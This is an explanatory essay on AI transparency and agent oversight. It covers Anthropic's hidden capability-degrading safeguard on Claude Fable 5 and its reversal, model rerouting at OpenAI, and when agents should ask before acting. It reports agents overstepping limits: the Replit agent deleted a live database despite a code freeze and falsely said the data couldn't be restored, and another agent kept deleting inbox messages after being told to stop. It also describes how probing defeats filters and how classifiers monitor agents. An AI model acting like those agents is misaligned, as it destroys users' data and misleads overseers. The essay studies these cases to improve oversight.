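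However, the assistant shouldn't invent a reason. If it told Maria it didn't know the amount, she might give up, assuming the amount was hard to find.

An assistant should mention an omission when it withholds something the person asked for or would need in order to use the answer safely. Other omissions don't need a mention, because any answer leaves out most of what the assistant could have written, and users would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every answer.

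Occasionally, an assistant can't name what it left out without revealing the information it is withholding. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products they should never mix, and the assistant omits one combination because its rules treat that combination as a recipe for a poisonous gas. The assistant can still say that the list is incomplete and that the person should check the labels before mixing anything. This is much safer than letting them believe that every pair not on the list is harmless.

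## May an AI provider hide its safeguards from users?

Training an assistant to say what it leaves out doesn't guarantee honest answers, because the provider can also change the instructions the model reads, alter the model while it runs, or pass a request to a different model. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a safeguard that secretly weakened some answers. The company dropped the secrecy within about two days, but its reason for the secrecy applies to many other filters.

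### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but adds classifiers to prevent misuse. If a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's reasoning, often to train a rival model), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Switching a request to a different, usually less capable, model than the one the user chose is called a fallback. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quotes the launch announcement in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

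The passage that Lambert quotes lists only those three areas. A fourth appeared on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures. When a classifier detected "frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train large language models or designing chips for them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the original text, since replaced, on his blog. As Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, shows, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and gave three examples of how they might work:

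- **Prompt modification** changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, which the provider can then apply to particular requests.

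Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban did little to stop people who were willing to break it.

In effect, Anthropic was making its model sandbag. Under the company's own constitution, Claude should not present a deliberately worse answer as its best, although here the company made the choice, not the model.

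In the revised system card, Anthropic describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase those signs. When the company interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguards, the model preferred the visible replacement but still had some concerns.

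### The criticism and the reversal

Critics complained that Anthropic was withholding help with AI research and, separately, that it was doing so secretly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected mainly to the withholding. He pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, feared for research that applies AI to diseases such as cancer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it supported the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

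Lambert cared more about the secrecy. He found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why AI research didn't have a visible filter too. In his view, a model that becomes less intelligent "without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI".

Anthropic announced late on Wednesday that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The company warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

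Anthropic kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also defended it on national security grounds, arguing that foreign adversaries could use Claude to optimise their own AI chips. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had broken. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals. Notifying users that they have lost access can't settle that disagreement, because it gives them no reason to accept the loss.

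### Who receives the new notices

The revised card describes different notices for different ways of using the model. Many people use it through the API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own programs.

| Where the request comes from | What happens if a classifier flags it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus answers | The user, from a notice that names the model |
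| The API, by default | Nobody answers | The developer's program, from a refusal with a category |
| The API, with fallback switched on | Another model answers | The developer's program, from a record in the response |
| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus answers, and the customer can't change this | Whoever reads the session events, a running record of what the software did |

Only Anthropic's own apps show the notice directly to the user. If a pharmacist uses an assistant that a small company built on the API, and a classifier flags a question, Anthropic sends the notice to the company's software. The pharmacist sees it only if the company has written code to pass it on.

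A careless developer could easily miss a refusal. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives as a successful response with a field that marks it as a refusal. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the content is empty. A program that checks only for error codes would treat this as an answer and show the pharmacist a blank space.

Later answers from the weaker model are even easier to miss. After one fallback, the API can send the rest of the conversation straight to that model for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would probably decline again. These answers don't carry the marker that shows a handover, because no model declined the requests. The developer can still identify them from the model name in the response and from the usage record, but a developer who watches only for the marker will miss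 them.

The refusal normally includes one of five categories, such as "frontier_llm" for work on competing models. It can also have no category, which the guide describes as normal and permanent. The developer then knows that a classifier acted but can't tell the user why.

### The argument for hiding a safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of why it originally hid its safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", Anthropic wrote, and making them robust takes time. Probing means sending many inputs and using the responses to work out what a filter blocks. Anthropic said hidden safeguards could be narrower, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

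The reasoning works for filters in general:

1. A filter that announces its decisions tells the sender which side of the line each request fell on.
2. Someone who sends enough variations can find one that gets them what they want and stays just outside the line.
3. To prevent this, the provider moves the line outwards, and the filter starts to catch harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
4. If the filter announces nothing, the sender has to judge from the quality of each answer, which is slow and uncertain.
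5. The provider can then keep the line close to the requests it really wants to stop, and fewer innocent people run into it.

Some evidence supports the third step. Anthropic calls the extra area inside the line a "safety margin" and says it made this larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It accepts that the margin blocks some harmless requests. The day after the launch, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a fallback. The difference in scale also fits, since the visible filters affected up to 5% of sessions and the hidden one only about 0.03% of traffic. This comparison is weak, though, because sessions and traffic are different units, and many more people ask about biology than about training language models.

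EU law applies similar reasoning to spam, which platforms can remove without telling the sender why. The argument is partly about fairness to ordinary users, who would otherwise suffer for a problem that a few attackers create.

An example with invented numbers shows when hiding a safeguard would be better. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 270 are the kind it wants to stop. A hidden filter flags 300, including all 270. A visible filter has to be ten times as broad, so it flags 3,000.

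| | Hidden filter | Visible filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 30 | 2,730 |
| Cost of each to the user | 5 hours on a bad answer | 1 minute to read the notice and retry |
| Total cost | 150 hours | 45.5 hours |

The visible filter is better here although it makes 91 times as many mistakes, because each mistake wastes much less of the user's time. Hiding the filter would be better if a spoiled answer wasted less than 91 minutes, or if the fallback model were so weak that a visible mistake wasted more than about three minutes. The argument for hiding is therefore reasonable and can't be dismissed on principle alone. But it is based only on the number of mistakes, not on how much time each one wastes, and a person who doesn't know that an answer is bad can keep relying on it for a long time.

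### What hiding does to everyone else

The first reply is that users can't report a false positive they can't see. When the reporter asked about protein, the mistake was obvious and embarrassing. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 was answering the question normally. The article doesn't establish that the complaint led to the correction, but Anthropic asks users on its help pages to report wrong blocks and says the reports help it narrow the safeguards. If the filter is hidden, the provider can find false positives only by reviewing flagged requests itself. Its reviewers can misjudge an unusual request in the same way the classifier did, and they have no user to correct them. Anthropic expected "very few false positives" and may have been right, but its users could not have tested that.

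Research results would also become less reliable. Anthropic's own tests show how much a record of fallbacks helps. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, the company reports these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials. If those trials had gone as well as Opus 4.8's usually do, and the others as well as Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score was lower, which suggests that the flagged tasks were harder than average for Opus 4.8 or that changing models partway through hurt performance, though chance may explain part of the gap. A researcher can investigate this because the fallbacks are on record. If the safeguard had silently weakened one answer in five, the researcher would have seen only that Fable 5 did worse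 than Mythos 5, and might have concluded that the two models had different weights.

Outside researchers now have tools for handling refusals. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can switch to a fallback model when a classifier declines a request. If there is no fallback, or the fallback models also decline, it records the refusal and its category. Testers can then tell whether the model was unable to do a task or the provider blocked it. Studies of how well AI can do AI research are important for judging the risk that worried Anthropic, and a hidden safeguard would have kept testers from making this distinction.

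A hidden safeguard can also expand without anyone outside the company noticing. The 0.03% figure was Anthropic's own estimate at launch. If the actual figure had later risen to 0.3%, users might have sensed that the model was getting worse, but they could not have known that a safeguard was the cause. Visible safeguards did spread during 2026. Anthropic added the frontier-development classifiers to Opus 5.5, which isn't a Fable model, and updated the biology classifier on Fable 5 and 5.1 on 6 August. Users can read about both changes on Anthropic's help pages and compare those pages with the notices they receive.

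Outside checks matter more here because the provider stands to gain from the restriction. Anthropic gave a safety reason for it, but its guide for developers describes the same category as covering help with "competing AI models". When a rule protects both the public and a company's market position, the company is badly placed to judge alone how widely to apply it.

Anthropic's reason also doesn't explain why it hid this safeguard and not the others. People who want to build weapons have at least as much reason to probe a filter as people who want to train a language model, and the harm could be far worse. Yet the biology and cyber filters were visible from the start. The difference seems to have been time, since the company says it wanted to deploy Fable 5 quickly. But in the same week it replaced the hidden filter with a visible one by accepting more false positives, which it could have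 done at launch.

### Which answers did the safeguard spoil?

One defence of the original policy is that Anthropic disclosed it in its system card. This deserves some credit, because otherwise the policy might never have become known. If companies conclude from the backlash that they should leave such disclosures out, users will be worse off. But people who read the card still couldn't tell which of their answers the safeguard had affected.

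Suppose someone gets a bad answer and wonders whether the safeguard caused it. Let t be the share of their requests that trigger the safeguard, and f the share of other requests that go wrong for ordinary reasons. If the safeguard spoils every answer it touches, then:

chance that the safeguard caused a bad answer = t ÷ (t + (1 − t) × f)

With ordinary failures at 5%, 10,000 requests give these results:

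| Trigger rate | Spoiled by the safeguard | Ordinary failures | Chance that the safeguard caused a given bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 3 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 3% | 300 | 485 | 38% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 350 | 90% |

The top row uses Anthropic's average rate, at which it makes sense to blame a bad answer on the model or the wording of the question. That average describes hardly any organisation, because the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of them. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would trigger on 0.03% ÷ 0.1%, or 30%, of their requests. A specialist in one of those organisations should then suspect the safeguard after almost every bad answer. If these organisations instead used Claude ten times as much as the average customer, the rate would be 3%, and the safeguard would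 be the less likely explanation.

Nobody outside Anthropic could know which row applied to them. A doctoral student might train small language models on a few rented chips, using some of the same code as frontier development at a tiny fraction of the scale. The classifier might flag none of this work or a third of it, so the student's estimate after a bad answer could reasonably be anywhere between 0.6% and 90%.

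Research is also harder than you would expect from the 5%. If 40% of the student's requests fail anyway, the chance at a trigger rate of 30% falls from 90% to 52%. The student can't tell whether to rewrite the question, switch models or give up on the idea, and might report that a method doesn't work when the safeguard had spoiled the code.

These figures apply only if the student recognises a bad answer. If a weakened answer looks fine, the student sees no failure to explain and carries the error into their work.

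Disclosing a hidden safeguard also casts doubt on answers that the safeguard never touched. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world for his own work on building models. At Anthropic's estimated rate, 9,997 of every 10,000 answers were unaffected, but someone in his field could not tell which ones.

### Reroutings at OpenAI and Anthropic

Other providers' users have also discovered that a different model was answering them.

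In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that sent messages about sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Some users noticed a change in tone and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which one was active if the user asked. Disclosure only on request is level 8 on the ten-level scale of automation, and it helps only users who already suspect a switch. OpenAI later added a label.

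The argument about probing hardly applies to this case, because most of the users were not trying to get around the safeguards. The better argument for silence is that it is kinder, because a person who has just described a bereavement may not want to read that a classifier has marked the message as sensitive. But a label that names the model without giving the reason avoids most of that problem and still lets the user know that a different model is answering.

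OpenAI rerouted requests in Codex, its programming agent, for a different reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, called the model the company's most capable coding agent to date. Automatic monitors looked for suspicious cyber activity and sent flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. A week after the launch, a paying user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, that Codex had become much slower that afternoon and felt very different. The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the response.

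By the end of April, Codex also showed a notice in the program itself, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all requests from an account until the restriction ended or the user verified their work through a programme called Trusted Access. Vaughan also found dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work had been flagged. The reports don't show how often the classifier was wrong, because the number of correct flags is unknown, but they gave OpenAI specific cases to examine.

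Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026 with a visible fallback to Sonnet 5 for higher-risk cyber requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the first Sonnet with such safeguards, which it needed because its cyber abilities were comparable to those of the larger Opus 5.

The notice is particularly important for this model. Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Sonnet 5 scores 10.3%, so a programmer whose request triggers the classifier may get help from a model that fails at most tasks of that kind. Without a notice, the programmer might blame Sonnet 5.5 or spend hours trying to fix a prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

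| System | How users could first find out | What the provider added later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | By asking which model was active | A label |
| Codex, February 2026 | By reading detailed logs | A notice in the program |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Not at all for a particular answer | A notice and a label |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | From a visible fallback | Nothing needed |

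All three systems that began with little or no notice later added a notice. These cases are known because a user noticed the safeguard or a company published the policy. The table would omit any safeguard that nobody has detected or disclosed, so it doesn't show that the industry has given up hidden safeguards.

### How newer models handle a flagged request

Anthropic now describes a similar system for several of its models, including Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When the model changes, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the response. Anthropic says people who work in cybersecurity should expect "high fallback rates", and it does not recommend the models for professional biology research. This policy disclosure is useful because a biologist can choose another tool before starting a project.

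Opus 5.5 has similar notices. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for sensitive biology and frontier development. It blocks outright any attempt to extract its reasoning.

Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit it or send it to a less capable model. This is close to the proposal at the top of the five-step scale. The setting suits someone who would rather have no answer than a weaker one, such as a researcher running an experiment. For most people the default is probably better, since they get an answer at once and can see which model it came from.

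Users could still be confused about which model is answering and what triggered a fallback. After a fallback, the app stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Someone who misses the notice might keep asking questions without realizing the model has changed, although the label on each response should help. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a request to summarize a long report may trigger a fallback because of a single paragraph. Unless the notice points to that paragraph, the user has to guess what caused it.

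OpenAI takes a somewhat different approach for developers who use its GPT-6 models. Its developer documentation describes safeguards that respond when suspicious cyber activity in a customer's traffic exceeds a threshold. Customers who want the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model need approval and must register the network addresses they will use. A threshold on traffic is harder to probe, because no single request reveals where the threshold is. It is also harder to explain to an honest customer, since the request that crosses it may be no more suspicious than the 50 before it. A helpful notice would have to describe the pattern of requests as well as the last one.

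### What a provider can keep secret

A provider can reasonably keep a safeguard's exact rule, threshold and classifier scores private, provided that it tells the user when it has replaced or weakened an answer. The API's refusals already work roughly like this, since they usually name a broad category and give a short explanation without identifying the words that caused the decision. The notice doesn't stop attackers from probing, because they still learn that a request failed, but it gives honest users the most important information, which is that the answer was replaced or weakened.

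Providers can also secretly monitor for misuse without changing any answers. If a company notices that one account has sent 5,000 slight variations of the same request, it can have staff investigate and close the account. The attacker doesn't learn how they were detected. This monitoring raises privacy questions, but it doesn't make honest users' results unreliable.

Another option is to make probing more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before the model has written anything, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It does this only for biology, distillation and frontier development. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), a refused request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents, and 10,000 of them cost $40. A rival AI company would hardly notice $40, so the charge can't do much by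 itself. Honest users also pay when Anthropic refuses their requests by mistake.

Anthropic chose those three categories because, as of September 2026, they had its lowest false positive rates. In June, the company had expected that a visible safeguard on frontier development would catch more harmless requests while it refined the classifiers. About three months later, that category had one of the lowest false positive rates. This is only relative to Anthropic's other classifiers, some of which are often wrong, and it doesn't show how many people have found a way around the safeguard. Still, it suggests that the drawback of visibility was largely temporary, which weakens the original argument.

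Checking who is asking can also help. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it considers how trustworthy an account appears when refining its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5. A hospital laboratory and an anonymous new customer can then get different treatment for the same question. But a university AI safety researcher works in neither field and might need a similar programme to use these models' full capabilities.

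A provider may have a better case for hiding a safeguard in an emergency. Suppose it discovers that attackers are using its model to work on a dangerous pathogen, and a robust visible filter will take four days to build. The provider could refuse every request in that field until the filter is ready, which would be honest but would also stop much legitimate medical research. If it silently weakens a few answers instead, it will have a record of which ones. On the fifth day, it could notify the affected users, except those it still suspects, so that researchers who had relied on those answers could discard them and redo the work.

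## When should an AI agent ask first, report afterwards or simply proceed?

An agent can make changes that outlast the conversation. A user can ignore a chat assistant's poor answer, but once an agent has moved a colleague's file or sent an email, somebody has to deal with the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much an agent does alone, however capable it is. The same model can therefore ask before every step in one product and act without asking in another.

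### Sorting the steps of one task

Suppose Leila asks an agent to tidy her team's shared folder and email her four colleagues a list of the final documents. How the agent should treat each step depends partly on whether anyone can undo it, whether it affects people other than Leila, and how far it is from what she asked for.

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | Does it affect others? | Did Leila ask for it? | Sensible treatment |
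|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files and their dates | Nothing changes | No | Yes | Proceed |
| Move 400 files into new subfolders | Yes, with a record of the old locations | Yes | Yes | Proceed, then report |
| Put 40 apparent duplicates in the trash | Yes, until the trash empties | Yes | Probably | Proceed, then report with a way to restore them |
| Delete the duplicates permanently | No | Yes | Not clearly | Ask |
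| Open a file of salaries to see where it belongs | No | Possibly | Doubtful | Ask |
| Email the list to four colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Show the draft and ask |
| Give an outside client access to the folder | Only the setting | Yes | No | Ask |

The agent needs Leila's approval before sending the email she requested, because she hasn't seen the wording or recipients it chose. Reading the draft takes her perhaps 20 seconds. If the agent sent the same list every Friday, she might reasonably let it go out without review. Opening the salary file changes nothing in the folder, but the agent can't undo reading it and might copy a figure into the email.

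Distance from the request is the hardest of the three to judge, because instructions like "clean up" and "tidy" are vague. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agents that overstepped, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

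Few steps are irreversible, at least in the work that agents do now. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and labelled 0.8% of them irreversible. An agent that asked only before those would ask about once in 125 actions. Nearly half the actions were software engineering, where people can usually restore earlier versions, so agents that handle payments or correspondence would probably have to ask more often. The few irreversible steps can still do much of the lasting damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 40% of the harm in the public reports it studied was at least partly permanent, counting only cases with a known outcome.

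Another test is whether the user can see what is changing. *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) describes *WebSeek*, a browser extension that helps people collect web data in tables and charts. Before WebSeek's AI alters a table or chart that is off the screen, it must ask permission and offer to take the user there. An agent following this rule could rearrange the subfolder Leila has open but would ask before touching another.

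The rule makes sense because a change in plain view hardly needs a report. But it is only a design decision so far. Huang and Narechania's exploratory study had 15 participants and did not compare the tool with and without the rule. The rule also suits an assistant working beside someone better than an agent working alone, because everything the agent does is off-screen.

### Prompts, plans and standing rules

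The simplest control is a permission prompt, which pauses the agent and shows the user the proposed action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's programming agent originally asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). For Leila, moving 400 files, discarding 40 and sending one email could mean 441 prompts, or about 37 minutes at five seconds each. The agent could move all 400 files with one command, but then she would have to work out what a long line of code does.

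With plan approval, the agent first lists what it intends to do, such as sorting 400 files into six subfolders, putting 40 duplicates in the trash and emailing four people. Leila can then object to the whole approach before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Someone may reject a safe plan because they would prefer four subfolders to six.

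A plan protects Leila only if the program makes the agent follow it. If the agent finds 200 more duplicates than it expected, it should stop and ask again. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the other respondents.

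Standing rules settle some decisions in advance. Leila might always allow moves within the folder, never allow permanent deletion and require the agent to ask before sending any email. A list of actions that need no approval is called an allowlist. Many agents match these rules against the text of a command, which doesn't reliably show what the command will do. A rule against the delete command "rm" doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python.

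Users also tend to write broad rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Rules about consequences, such as "spend money" or "delete something", are easier to understand, but they may not protect people better. Yan compared three ways of supervising the same simulated day, in which the agent tried seven actions beyond its task:

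| Method | Average prompts | Overstepping actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model approves safe actions and passes on the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved about two-thirds of the overstepping actions that reached them. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan did not test this. Yan also assigned later recruits only to this group, so it may have differed from the others in other ways.

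In the middle group, the model asked users to approve all seven overstepping actions and only three others, yet people still approved 46% of the seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people more careful. A day of 18 actions may be too short for people to start approving prompts out of habit, so fewer prompts could still help someone who would otherwise see hundreds.

### What different agents allow by default

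*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also compares how popular coding agents treat files when they use their built-in tools. Five of them show how much the defaults differ:

| Agent | Files in the project | Files elsewhere | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in its older manual mode | Asks before changes | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows changes | Asks before reading, refuses changes | On |
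| Cursor | Allows changes | Allows changes | On |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before changes | Refuses | Optional |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks before changes | Refuses | Optional |

A sandbox restricts which files and services a command can reach, and agents can often run commands inside it without asking first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox doesn't protect files inside its limits, so if Leila's agent can work anywhere in the shared folder, it can also ruin anything there.

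Codex and Cursor may also offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Leila should treat that offer as a new decision. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish between approving one action and approving a type of action for the whole session or longer. The longer approval saves time, but she may have forgotten it by the time the agent uses it for something else.

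### Automatic review

Claude Code has since moved away from asking about every change. In its auto mode, a classifier checks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic began making this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that a harmful action is safe. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reasons through anything flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

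Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked only 0.4%. But together they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly labelled the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed changes did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier is therefore least reliable at judging how much a vague request allows, which is also the hardest question for Leila's agent.

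After a block, agents look for other ways to finish the task. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that it can feel like overreach if they objected to the purpose. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that attempt and asked the user what to do next.

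### Checkpoints, undo and logs

A checkpoint is a saved state that the user or the agent can return to. If checkpoints are reliable, an agent can work first and let the user judge the result, which is easier than judging a command before it runs.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, an experimental file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. By default, it takes a checkpoint after every command. The agent can see exactly which files a command changed and can reverse its own mistakes. YoloFS still asks the user before any action that a checkpoint can't reverse, such as reading a secret key.

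In a test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent judged the changes appropriate, but the user could still accept or reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it and interrupted the user less.

This works well for Leila's 440 moved or discarded files, provided she looks at the summary before accepting it. It works less well if her colleagues are editing the same files, because she may have to reconcile their new versions with the agent's. Ordinary version control also doesn't cover files outside the project or files it is set to ignore, and an agent with enough access can delete the history itself. Restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

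An activity log would show Leila where every file used to be, if she thought to look. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### How people supervise agents in practice

People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

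Anthropic's explanation, which is plausible, is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. But the figures don't show that watching prevents harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier, or may take on harder work that needs more guidance.

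Watching works best when turns are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long. Watching also can't prevent an action that takes a second and can't be undone. Leila can stop the agent after it has misfiled ten documents, but she probably couldn't react in time to stop it from sending an email.

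Agents also stop themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval for an action in 11%. These questions may be more useful than permission prompts because they come from uncertainty about what the user wants. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

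Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions carelessly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code is no substitute for reviewing actions, because a harmful action, such as reading a password, may leave the code unchanged.

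Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The study recruited through social media and a paid research panel and relied on self-reported habits, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a general warning that agents can be dangerous seems unlikely to make people read approval prompts.

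The survey is a better guide to when an agent should ask. In it, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. They had more often intervened because an agent misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Asking early what "tidy" means might therefore save Leila more trouble than prompting her before every move.

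### When an agent speaks for someone

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents debate on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it joins new debates and posts opinions without asking. The user can later edit or withdraw anything it posted. A weekly email shows them one recent action, chosen because it seems especially likely to misrepresent them.

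Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had posted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. Low and colleagues can't tell whether the others agreed with what their agents wrote or never looked, but there are signs that some opinions needed correcting. Opinions that agents wrote alone resembled each other more than those written after an interview on the topic, and in one debate 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough, since it includes only 33 opinions from interviews.

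Revising an opinion may lead the agent to update its notes for future debates, but it doesn't change the agent's earlier posts on similar subjects. An agent that posts more therefore leaves its user with more to correct.

This is a small experimental site, and people would probably pay more attention to emails sent to their colleagues. But it shows that reporting afterwards works only if the person reads the report and acts on it. When an agent publishes something in a person's name, others may have read it long before the weekly email arrives. It would be safer for the agent to ask before its first post on a topic and then reuse that answer.

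### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by rolling back to an earlier state.

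Deleting a live database is hard to reverse, affects other people and, in this case, was expressly forbidden. By any of the three tests, the agent should have asked first. Lemkin had in effect required approval, but only through instructions that the agent could ignore. Yan describes a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

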